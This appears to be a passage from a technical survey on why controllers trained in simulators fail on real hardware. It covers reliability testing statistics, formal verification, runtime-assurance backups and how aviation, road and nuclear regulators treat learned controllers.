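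$$\tau_{\max}(v)=\begin{cases}\tau_0 & |v|<v_1\\[2pt] \tau_0\left(1-\dfrac{|v|-v_1}{v_2-v_1}\right) & v_1\le |v|\le v_2\\[2pt] 0 & |v|>v_2\end{cases}$$

Suppose a motor can deliver up to 60 newton-metres at speeds up to 10 radians per second, and that this limit then falls linearly to zero at 20. At 15 radians per second the motor can deliver only 30 newton-metres, but a simulator with a fixed limit of 60 would let the policy use all 60.

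Wang and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to do flips, breakdancing and other acrobatics. They then added three changes to the training, one after another, and tried each version on the robot:

| Motion | Original policy | Motor limits added | Wider randomization added | Penalty for hard braking added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Unstable | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Breakdancing | Unstable | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
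| Acrobatics | Failed | Unstable | Power protection cut in | Stable |

Each kind of motion became stable after a different change, which is better evidence of what caused each failure than a comparison of only the first and last versions. But the changes were cumulative, so the penalty for hard braking might not have been enough without the other two changes. The table gives a category for each motion but not the number of attempts. Across all motions, the final policy still failed in 14 of 157 attempts.

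*Booster Lab* (2026) took a simpler approach with the Booster T1 humanoid. The researchers measured how each motor's torque varies with speed and set fixed torque and speed limits at the point where torque begins to fall. This keeps the simulated motor out of the range where a fixed torque limit would be wrong.

A robot can also complete its task while straining its motors. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026), a policy with stiffer joint settings completed all the tested motions on hardware, but the robot's ankles oscillated after a crouch. Peak torque was 75.2 newton-metres, compared with 54.5 for the gentler settings, while the average over all joints was almost the same (4.53 compared with 4.52). Neither the success rate nor the average torque would have revealed the strain, much as the tracking error did not reveal the disruption on TCV.

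### A fall that nobody could reproduce

Dao and Fern also report a failure whose cause they could not find. The humanoid Digit fell backward every time they commanded its policy to walk backward. They tried the method that had worked for the spring, adjusting the simulator until the simulated joint readings and commands had nearly the same distribution as the recorded ones. But Digit had never managed to walk backward, so the recordings contained no valid examples of it. None of the adjustments reproduced the fall in simulation, and the robot kept falling with the retrained policies.

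Including the falls in the data would not have solved the problem. Many wrong changes to a simulator will make a simulated robot fall, so reproducing the falls would not identify their real cause. Falls are also chaotic, and a policy's commands become erratic in states it rarely reached in training.

The symptom alone often doesn't identify the cause either. For example, according to Aljalbout and colleagues' survey, both worn parts and actuator delays can make a robot unstable. Operators of a hazardous plant would have the same trouble explaining an accident if their recordings covered normal running and the collapse but little of the loss of control in between.

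### Checks that would have caught these failures

For most of these failures, hindsight suggests a check that would probably have exposed the problem. It also shows that some common precautions would not have helped:

| Cause | Would probably have caught it | Would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited errors | Testing at several noise levels or in a second simulator | More training at the same noise level |
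| Sensor errors | Simulating the sensors' range limits and shared errors | Randomizing the physics while giving the policy exact positions |
| Missing situations | Comparing the training scenarios with a list of expected conditions | A more accurate physics engine |
| Missing physics | Predicting new recordings of the same task on the hardware | Wider ranges for the existing parameters |
| Motor limits | Measuring torque at high speed | Recordings of slow movements |

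Most of these checks require someone to suspect the right part of the system. An engineer who had never seen an accelerometer saturate might not think to simulate its range limit.

Bahnam and colleagues ran each of their MonoRace policies 100 times in simulation, varying every physical parameter by up to 30%, and about 90% of the runs succeeded. The average simulated completion times closely matched the real ones. Even with this variation, the simulated crash rates were less accurate, because the simulator did not properly represent the errors in camera-based position estimates that caused some of the real crashes.

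### How often such failures happen

One failure whose cause is well traced is enough to prove that a mechanism exists. Estimating how often it occurs also requires the number of comparable attempts and a consistent definition of failure, and race results provide neither. Swift's race rules allowed a drone to continue after a crash, and if neither drone could finish, the one that got further won. Swift may therefore have hit gates in races it won. The official results for the Abu Dhabi final list no finishing time for either MonoRace or its human opponent, yet MonoRace won the tournament.

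Published failures are also a biased sample, because researchers fix many problems before they publish and mainly describe the version that worked. Even when they count failures, they may not explain them. MonoRace's most reliable policy failed in five of 43 flights, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of these to development or hardware problems, a description that could cover many causes.

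Failures that are easy to diagnose are probably overrepresented among those with a known cause. The saturated accelerometer showed clearly in the flight recordings, but Digit's falls left Dao and Fern no usable evidence. If most published explanations concerned motors, the reason could be that motors cause most failures or only that motors are easy to measure.

For machines in everyday use, incident databases have the advantage of not depending on researchers choosing to publish, but they rarely record how a controller was trained. Investigators therefore usually cannot tell from them whether a simulator error contributed to an accident.

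## Rare dangerous failures: test counts, formal proofs and backup controllers

Case reports cannot give a failure rate, and on a hazardous plant the acceptable rate may be too low to measure by waiting for failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They argue this is not unreasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

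### Counting failure-free hours

Suppose a controller fails dangerously with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the other trials. It then gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, an engineer needs enough failure-free trials that a controller with rate $p$ would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

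$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \;\geq\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Running a hundred copies in parallel would still take 3,400 years. In general, showing that the failure rate is below $p$ takes about $3/p$ trials or hours if no failures occur, and about $4.7/p$ if one does. These figures assume that the controller and its operating conditions stay the same throughout.

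Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reached the same conclusion for conventional software. They also asked whether engineers could shorten testing by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In data from six programs, the failure rate fell steeply as programmers removed bugs. Even if that trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. A team that retrains a policy after every failure faces the same difficulty, and the retraining may introduce new faults.

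Slow systems are a partial exception. If a program receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's estimate of the testing time drops to 16 days. Testing this fast requires a way to tell whether each output is correct. A learned controller for a chiller plant acts only every five minutes, but whether its actions are correct depends on how the plant responds, and nobody can make the plant run thousands of times faster.

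### The driving calculation and the replies to it

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the rule to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so showing that driverless cars do better would take 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

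Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange, objected to the assumption of 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 400 years would fall to 14. Waymo's record partly supports this objection. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's first figure. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Injuries are common enough for this to be strong evidence. The figures are weaker evidence about deaths, because Waymo counts them together with serious injuries. A new type of power plant also has no fleet that could accumulate hours this quickly.

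Another reply is that nobody starts from ignorance. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask how confident the engineers were before the test. Let $\theta$ be their prior confidence that the failure rate is at most some very low target $\epsilon$. Zhao and colleagues then assume the least favourable case compatible with that belief. With no failures, this puts the rate at $\epsilon$ if the engineers are right and just above the claimed limit $p$ if they are wrong. Reaching 95% confidence in the claim then takes approximately

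$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

failure-free miles. Suppose the target is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the claim is only that it is as safe as they are. Engineers who start out 90% confident need 69 million miles, and engineers who start out 10% confident need 476 million. No amount of driving supports a claim better than $\epsilon$.

The same method shows how much further driving a software update requires. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles. If the engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, they still need about 19 million more miles. If they are only 80% sure, they need about 170 million. For a learned policy, 99% confidence may be hard to justify. On OpenAI's robot hand, two policies scored nearly the same in simulation but differed fivefold on hardware.

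In the same exchange as Jones, Strigini defended RAND's calculation as a check on overoptimistic claims, but noted that confidence after a test depends heavily on confidence before it. Littlewood and Strigini had illustrated this with the extreme case of an observer who has no prior knowledge. After seeing $t_0$ hours without a failure, the observer should assign a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ to another $t$ hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a further million is 0.1%.

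### Redundant controllers

Engineers protect against broken hardware by installing several copies. They can try a similar approach with software by having separate teams write different versions and using the majority's output. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each of three versions fails independently once in a million executions, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion.

The assumption that failures are independent is hard to justify. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent. One reason, given by Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every version. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each of two versions independently fails in a tenth of those and never otherwise. Each version then fails once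 in 1,000 situations. If their failures were independent across all situations, both would fail together once in a million, but they do so once in 10,000.

*Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reviews the later research and finds clear evidence of some gain in reliability over a single version, but no agreement on its size. Policies trained in the same simulator are unlikely to fail independently, because if the simulator doesn't model a sticking joint, none of the policies in the vote will have trained with one.

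### Why simulated hours do not replace real ones

A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 processors can simulate three billion hours of operation in about four months. How much those hours establish about the plant depends on how far simulated and real behaviour differ.

Call the complete record of one run, with every state and command, a *trajectory*. The policy produces one probability distribution over trajectories in the simulator and another on the plant. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between them, which the simulation lemma measures for single steps. At worst, the whole share $d$ of the probability moves from safe trajectories to the set $F$ of dangerous ones, so

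$$P_{\text{real}}(F) \;\leq\; P_{\text{sim}}(F) + d.$$

Suppose ten billion simulated one-hour runs end without a failure, which puts the simulated failure rate below about three in ten billion. If a valve on the real plant jams once in 100,000 hours and the simulated valve never jams, $d$ is at least 0.00001. The real failure rate could then be more than 30,000 times the simulated limit, and more runs of the same simulator would not reveal this.

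Using this inequality to claim a failure probability below one in a billion requires showing that $d$ is that small too. A controller that acts 100 times a second issues 360,000 commands an hour, so $d$ is small enough over an hour if the simulator misplaces less than about $3\times10^{-15}$ of the probability at each step. But if the simulator leaves out a valve that can jam, only real data can reveal the problem. Showing by observation that the valve jams less than once in a billion hours takes three billion real hours without a jam.

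The inequality is often very pessimistic because, as in the simulation lemma, $d$ also counts harmless differences. Engineers can reduce $d$ by comparing only what matters, such as whether the pressure exceeds its limit, but they then need real data on events that almost never happen. Physical knowledge helps more than counting here. For example, engineers can base an argument on the fact that a heater cannot exceed its maximum power, however long it runs.

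### Searching for rare failures

Random runs are slow to find the rare failures that a simulator can reproduce. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more frequent, then corrects the estimated failure rate for the change. Suppose a simulated drone crashes only if a strong gust and a camera dropout happen on the same flight, and each has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A crash then occurs on average once in 100 million flights. With importance sampling, the program draws each event with a probability of 1 in 10, so that 1% of flights crash, and counts each crash as one millionth of a crash. Ten thousand flights give about 100 crashes and an estimate of the crash rate accurate to roughly 10%.

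The estimate depends on the simulator's assumptions. If vibration in a strong gust makes the camera drop out one time in 100, the real crash rate is 100 times higher than the estimate. Flight conditions also affected the camera on Bahnam and colleagues' racing drone, where hard thrust bent the cables.

*Adaptive stress testing*, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses reinforcement learning to find disturbances that make a controller fail. The learning program chooses the disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft, while the controller stays fixed. At each step, the program's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. If the run ends without a failure, the program also receives a penalty, which is larger the further the run was from failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest-scoring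 run is the most likely path to a failure. Lee and colleagues used the method to find near-collisions in simulations of aircraft using ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft.

Such a search can find failures in hours that random runs would miss for years, and each result is a concrete scenario that engineers can examine. If the scenario is physically possible, they have found a fault in the controller or a reason to test it on hardware. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, because the program may have missed one or the simulator may be unable to reproduce it.

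### Proofs about neural controllers

A proof can cover every state in a range, including those no test visits. A well-known test case is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed the system's large table of advice into 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes the positions and speeds of two aircraft as input and recommends a turn or "clear of conflict". In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks never recommend "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching from directly ahead within a stated range of distances. They found violations of some other properties.

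The method works because each neuron outputs either its input or zero. Once a program has fixed which neurons output zero, the network is a linear function and easy to check. There are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, but the program can rule out most of them in large groups. Such a proof covers only the network's advice, not whether the aircraft collide, which also depends on how they move.

*Closed-loop verification* includes the motion. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the plant by

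$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \big(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \epsilon_t\big)\,\delta, \qquad \epsilon_t \in E,$$

where $u$ is the policy, $F$ and $B$ describe the physics, $\delta$ is the time step and $E$ is the set of permitted disturbances. The program starts from a whole set of initial states and computes the *reachable set*, every state the plant could be in after one step, then two, and so on. The policy is safe if no reachable set up to the time limit contains a dangerous state and every trajectory reaches its goal.

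Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute, so programs use simpler sets that contain them, and the excess can grow quickly. For example, the plant $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ might start between −1 and 1 under the policy $u = -0.5x$. A program that treats the plant and the policy separately calculates that $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the next state lies between −1.5 and 1.5. But $x+u$ equals $0.5x$, so the next state actually lies between −0.5 and 0.5. After ten steps, the program's limit is about 58 and the true one is about 0.001. Akinwande and colleagues avoid much of this excess by tracking how the policy's command depends on the state across time steps.

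A *barrier function* removes the time limit. It is a function $B(x)$ that is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every dangerous one. If the verifier can also prove that $B$ never goes from zero or below to a positive value in one step, the plant can never reach a dangerous state. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to train a policy and a barrier function together. During training, a program repeatedly searches for states that violate the conditions and adds them to the training data.

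System size remains the main obstacle to formal verification. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that reachability methods can handle controllers with at most hundreds of neurons. For planners with millions, it verifies only a small controller that tracks the planned path. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the best solvers in 2026 still cannot handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems, although their own method is a significant improvement. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) says that industry widely relies on sampling instead, which scales well but gives no formal guarantee.

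Designers can also choose controllers that are easier to verify. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses policies that are exactly equivalent to a logic circuit. When a closed-loop proof fails, a program works out which outputs must change and patches the circuit there. Earlier work found that such policies do about as well as ordinary networks on a simulated humanoid.

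Even a complete proof holds only for the model and its stated error bounds. With a disturbance of at most 0.2 per step, the example becomes $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + \epsilon_t$, and the plant in this case is dangerous when $|x| > 0.5$. The barrier function $|x| - 0.4$ proves that a plant starting within 0.4 of zero stays there forever. But if the real disturbance can reach 0.3, a plant starting at 0.4 can pass 0.5 in two steps.

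Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product itself. Unlike the distance $d$, an error bound allows small harmless differences without penalty. But if engineers support the bound by measurement alone, the same test count applies. If a million independent measurements all fall within the bound, they show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about three in a million exceed it.

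### Handing control to a backup

*Runtime assurance* leaves the learned policy unverified and surrounds it with simpler parts that engineers can check. Zhao and colleagues mention such subsystems in driverless cars, where they might do no more than bring the car to a safe stop. A typical arrangement repeats these steps many times a second:

1. A *monitor* estimates the plant's state from its sensors.
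2. It works out the worst state that the plant could reach before the next check, whatever the policy commands.
3. If that state lies in the *recoverable region*, where the backup controller can still keep the plant safe, the monitor passes on the policy's command.
4. Otherwise it switches to the backup, which keeps control until the plant is well inside the region again.

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system works in much the same way, with a human pilot in place of the policy. It compares the path of an automatic pull-up with a map of the terrain and takes over at the last moment.

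Suppose a drone descends at up to 10 metres per second. The backup applies full thrust, which slows the descent by 5 metres per second every second after a motor delay of 0.2 seconds. The drone can fall 2 metres during the delay and 10 while braking. It can fall another metre between checks, which are a tenth of a second apart, and the altimeter may read half a metre too high. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup when the measured height falls below 13.5 metres. With these numbers, the drone cannot hit the ground, whatever the policy commands.

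This is a strong guarantee, and it seems to remove any need to trust the policy. But every number in it describes the real drone:

| What is wrong | Assumed | Real | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter reads too high by | 0.5 m | 2 m | 3.9 m/s |
| Motor delay | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 4.5 m/s |
| Braking with a weak battery | 5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 4.5 m/s |

Engineers can allow for the weak battery by switching at 16 metres instead of 13.5, but they have to know that the battery weakens, and wider margins leave the policy less room to operate. The recoverable region comes from a model of the plant, which can omit the same physics as the training simulator. That model is easier to check, though, because it only has to describe one simple manoeuvre.

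The policy can also make its own safeguards less reliable. On Bahnam and colleagues' drone, hard manoeuvres saturated the accelerometer, and a monitor that relied on this sensor would have lost its estimate just when it was needed. A policy trained for performance may also often operate close to the switching limit, as BCOOLER did when it held the chilled water at its maximum temperature. Small errors in the limit then matter far more often than they would under a cautious human operator.

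Runtime assurance nevertheless makes testing much easier. Suppose the policy needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours and the backup fails in one rescue out of 10,000. A dangerous failure then happens once in ten million hours. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 30 million failure-free hours. Demonstrating the backup's failure rate takes about 30,000 successful rescues, which engineers can stage without waiting for the policy to go wrong. The staged rescues must be as difficult as the ones the policy will cause. Zhao and colleagues note that changing the learned part changes the failures that the safety subsystem has to handle, so rescues staged for one policy may not represent those the next policy will need.

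Some plants can fail too quickly for a backup controller to recover them. On DIII-D, a vertically drifting plasma could go from recoverable to unrecoverable between two consecutive checks by a monitor inside PACMAN. A tokamak with a learned magnetic controller would need a much faster monitor and a backup that can either stabilize a plasma already in motion or shut it down without damage.

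## What regulators accept as evidence: aircraft, road vehicles and nuclear plants

Engineers must convince a regulator that a learned controller is safe enough before putting it on an airliner or in a nuclear plant. As of December 2026, aviation authorities have guidance and drafts on machine learning, but no finished rules for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Road authorities have gone furthest in specifying when they will accept evidence from a simulator. Nuclear regulators in three countries have published shared, non-binding principles.

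### Reliability targets

The target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from guidance on the certification rules for large aircraft. The same guidance tolerates a *hazardous* failure, which might kill a few people on board, once in ten million hours. It tolerates a *major* failure, which adds to the crew's workload or may injure passengers, once in 100,000. Road and nuclear authorities use targets of other kinds:

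| Field | Target | Trouble-free evidence needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system, catastrophic failure | One in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |
| Fully automated road vehicle in the EU | One death in 10 million hours (indicative) | 30 million hours |
| Nuclear protection system that relies on software | Rarely credited with better than one failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |

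The road target is an example in EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, and manufacturers may justify a different one. Waymo's taxis had driven 271 million miles by June 2026. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is about 11 million hours, roughly a third of the hours required in the table. The nuclear figure is the only one engineers can reach by testing before a system enters service.

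Aviation authorities judge software by how rigorously it was developed, rather than requiring three billion hours of testing. They assign each piece a *design assurance level* from A, the highest, to E, according to the worst consequence of its failure, and demand more rigorous development at the higher levels. No calculation shows that level A development produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours. Authorities accept it because of long experience with conventional software, but that experience does not cover learned functions.

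### Why learned functions fit aviation's software rules badly

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its central idea is *traceability*. For example, if a system must switch off a heater above 60 °C, the developers turn this requirement into a more detailed one that specifies which sensor to read and how often. A programmer turns that into a few lines of code, and someone writes tests for each requirement. An auditor can start from any line of code and find the requirement it serves. If there is none, the developers have to remove the line or justify it.

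A neural network has no such chain. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its plans for machine learning on aircraft in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024. The roadmap gives the example of a network with thousands of weights that perform basic arithmetic and cannot be traced to higher-level requirements. In effect, the trained network is its own lowest-level requirement, and nobody can check it against the level above by reading it.

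DO-178C also requires developers to measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways, and at level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. But the code that runs a typical network is little more than a loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. A few inputs can satisfy all these criteria, and would usually still do so if the weights were random. Full coverage therefore provides almost no evidence about what the network has learned.

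SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the industry's gap analysis, set out to explain why existing standards cannot reliably be used for AI. Part of the old approach still works, because the FAA treats a trained model as a mathematical function and considers programming that function into an aircraft computer entirely traditional. The difficulty is showing that the function itself is acceptable.

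The FAA is exploring three *overarching properties* with NASA. *Intent* means that the specified behaviour is what people want. *Correctness* means that the system behaves as specified in all foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that anything the system does beyond its specification causes no unacceptable harm. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. This is reasonable for policies trained in simulators, because the shortcuts they learn from simulator errors are unspecified behaviour.

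### What the aviation drafts admit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement for traceability *learning assurance*. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the process as W-shaped. The conventional V-shaped process goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing, and the W adds phases for training and verifying a model. Developers define the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions the model has to handle. They then have to bound the trained model's errors on new data and show that it represents this range and stays stable in unusual cases.

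This process suits *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers. Developers can count its errors on examples held back from training and use that count to bound its future errors, provided that operation produces similar examples. In reinforcement learning, there is no list of correct commands, and the policy's own commands determine which states it meets. The simulator replaces the data set, so to show that the training data represent reality, developers must show that the simulator is faithful, including in states that only this policy would reach.

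Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper (March 2024) concentrated on supervised learning, added the first objectives for *unsupervised learning* (from unlabelled data) and postponed reinforcement learning. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning. In a separate formal rulemaking process, EASA published NPA 2025-07 in November 2025, a proposal responding to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

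SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing a joint industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. In August 2025, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). By early December 2026 it was still a draft, and EUROCAE's committee page (*WG-114*) listed 31 December as the new target.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Kinds of learning | Reinforcement learning |
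|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Supervised, some unsupervised | Postponed |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Proposal, comments closed in August | Adds further techniques | Included |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, comments closed in March | Supervised and unsupervised | To follow later |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | Any model that is fixed before use | No separate treatment |
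| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Supervised, offline | Left to the second issue |

The entry for NPA 2025-07 is based on Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EUROCAE plans to publish, in June 2027, an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require of the industry standard, so a standard that covers it is unlikely before then.

The drafts also limit how critical a learned function may be. Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept no learned component at level A or B, and unsupervised learning only at level D. The draft standard also stops at level C. For ground-based air traffic control systems, which use other scales, it allows functions one level more critical than EASA's initial limit, so a developer could follow the standard and still not get EASA's approval.

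Whether a policy falls within such a limit can depend on the aircraft it controls. The FAA notes that level D may be appropriate for a system that could cause a small uncrewed aircraft to lose control, whereas the same failure on an airliner could be catastrophic and require level A. It encourages companies to start with small drones, experimental aircraft and minor functions, and to use that experience to develop methods for more critical applications. In 2024, it thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

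EASA also classifies systems by how much authority people keep. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it may act automatically, but the person can override it at any time. Level 3 covers systems that act with limited or no human supervision, and only Proposed Issue 03 addresses it. A pilot has time to disconnect a learned autopilot in cruise, but probably not to correct a bad command in the last second before touchdown.

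### Learning in service

The FAA distinguishes *learned AI*, which is fixed before it flies, from *learning AI*, which keeps changing in operation. With learned AI, developers may collect data in flight and retrain, but every new version must go through safety assurance. The FAA considers learning AI a research topic that may need new regulations, and the draft industry standard excludes learning AI. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA's position is that certified systems may not learn in operation and that developers must introduce updates through controlled, documented changes.

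Engineers could therefore keep training a policy on real equipment during development, as Ankile and colleagues did with their humanoid, and freeze it before asking for approval. A policy with memory can adapt even after it is frozen. OpenAI's robot hand, for example, adjusted to a disabled joint while its weights stayed fixed. Such a policy presumably counts as learned AI under the FAA's definition, because the algorithm does not change. But its response to a sensor reading depends on what happened earlier, so testing single inputs is not enough.

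### Road vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonizes vehicle rules adopted the first global requirements for fully driverless vehicles. One of the two texts, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles. New UN regulations normally take effect about six months after the UN notifies member countries, so this one should take effect around the turn of the year. The other text is a global technical regulation for countries with different systems, including the United States.

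The rules center on a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, as Autonomous Vehicle International reports, and vehicles must record safety-relevant data. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system and must monitor their vehicles after approval. They must also combine virtual, track and road tests, according to the summary of the technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. Their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026).

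The EU had introduced similar requirements in Regulation 2022/1426, which it wrote for fully automated vehicles produced in small series. Two other documents, neither of which is law by itself, help manufacturers argue that a vehicle is safe. UL 4600, a US standard from 2020, lists topics that a safety case for an autonomous product should address but doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends the car industry's existing safety standards to AI components, including the data used to train them.

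In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but they include no driving test for software. The federal road safety agency can investigate defects and order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Federal regulators therefore receive most evidence about a driverless car after it is on the road. Some states add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits for driverless testing and for commercial service.

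### A credibility assessment, step by step

A *credibility assessment* is a documented argument that a simulator is accurate enough for a stated use. Regulation 2022/1426 sets out principles for this assessment. The manufacturer must document what the simulator can do, how accurate it is, whether its code and data are sound, what expertise its users need and whether it suits the planned tests. The approval authority reviews the documents.

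Suppose the maker of a driverless shuttle wants to simulate 10,000 versions of a scene in which a pedestrian steps into the road. The maker first defines the scope of its claim, for example that the shuttle stops short of the pedestrian from speeds of up to 40 km/h on dry and wet asphalt. The simulator must then accurately predict the gap that remains when the shuttle stops. The maker also lists known simplifications, such as a flat road and new tyres, and states how much of the safety case depends on the simulations, because greater dependence requires stronger evidence.

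Next, the maker checks the simulator itself. Engineers look for programming errors, repeat runs with smaller time steps and vary the inputs to find out which ones affect the results most. At 40 km/h the shuttle covers 1.1 metres in a tenth of a second, so an error of that size in the brake delay changes the gap by more than a metre. If a realistic error in tyre pressure changes the gap by only a few centimetres, the engineers should spend their time measuring the brake delay.

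The validation data must come from the real vehicle, and the engineers must not have used them to fit the simulator. The maker might run 20 emergency stops on a test track, covering the range of speeds and both surfaces, and then simulate the same stops.

It should choose the error metric and the acceptable error before looking at the results. Suppose the real gaps are on average 0.3 metres shorter than the simulated ones, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. A correlation would not reveal the constant shortfall of 0.3 metres. A *tolerance limit* takes account of both the shortfall and the scatter. For 20 tests with normally distributed errors, statistical tables give a factor of 2.4, so the limit is

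$$0.3 + 2.4\times 0.4 \approx 1.3 \text{ metres}.$$

The maker can then say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of real stops end no more than 1.3 metres closer to the pedestrian than the simulator predicts. A simulated run in which the shuttle stops one metre from the pedestrian should therefore not count as a success.

Finally, the maker states the limits of use. The assessment covers the tested speeds, surfaces, brakes and software, but not ice or 60 km/h, and the maker has to review it after changing the brake supplier. It also cannot support claims about rare failures, because up to 5% of real stops may exceed the 1.3-metre limit. Even 10,000 simulated successes would not show that the shuttle hits a pedestrian in fewer than one in 10,000 such encounters.

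The EU procedure concerns simulators that manufacturers use to test a vehicle. If the manufacturer also trained the driving policy in the simulator, the 20 stops may be misleading. The policy may have learned to brake late on wet paint because the simulated tyres grip slightly too well there, and a test driver would never brake on wet paint. The validation runs then have to include the manoeuvres that the trained policy chooses, and the manufacturer has to repeat the runs after each retraining.

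### Nuclear plants

In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a joint paper on AI. They state that it represents neither requirements nor guidance (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). Its topics include managing an AI system according to its level of autonomy and the consequences of its failure, and fitting AI into existing plants (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*).

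The three regulators also write that AI could be "dynamically retrained to benefit from new information and experience" (quoted in World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*). Aviation authorities currently rule out such retraining. The three regulators mention it as a possible benefit and do not commit to approving it.

In September 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held a workshop on how its existing rules would apply to AI. The *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* lists preparing for future safety reviews as one purpose of the workshop series. When a member of the public asked whether AI might withdraw control rods automatically, the NRC referred to earlier workshops for signs of what industry wants and said that it was preparing for possible future applications.

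Existing rules already make it difficult to use a learned controller for a reactor's safety functions. Nuclear engineers classify each function by its importance to safety. Reactor shutdown and cooling systems are in the highest class, where regulators expect redundant equipment and predictable behaviour. US design rules also require engineers to separate these systems from ordinary control, so that a failed controller cannot disable the shutdown system. A program that only recommends when to replace a pump needs far less evidence, as long as people check its advice.

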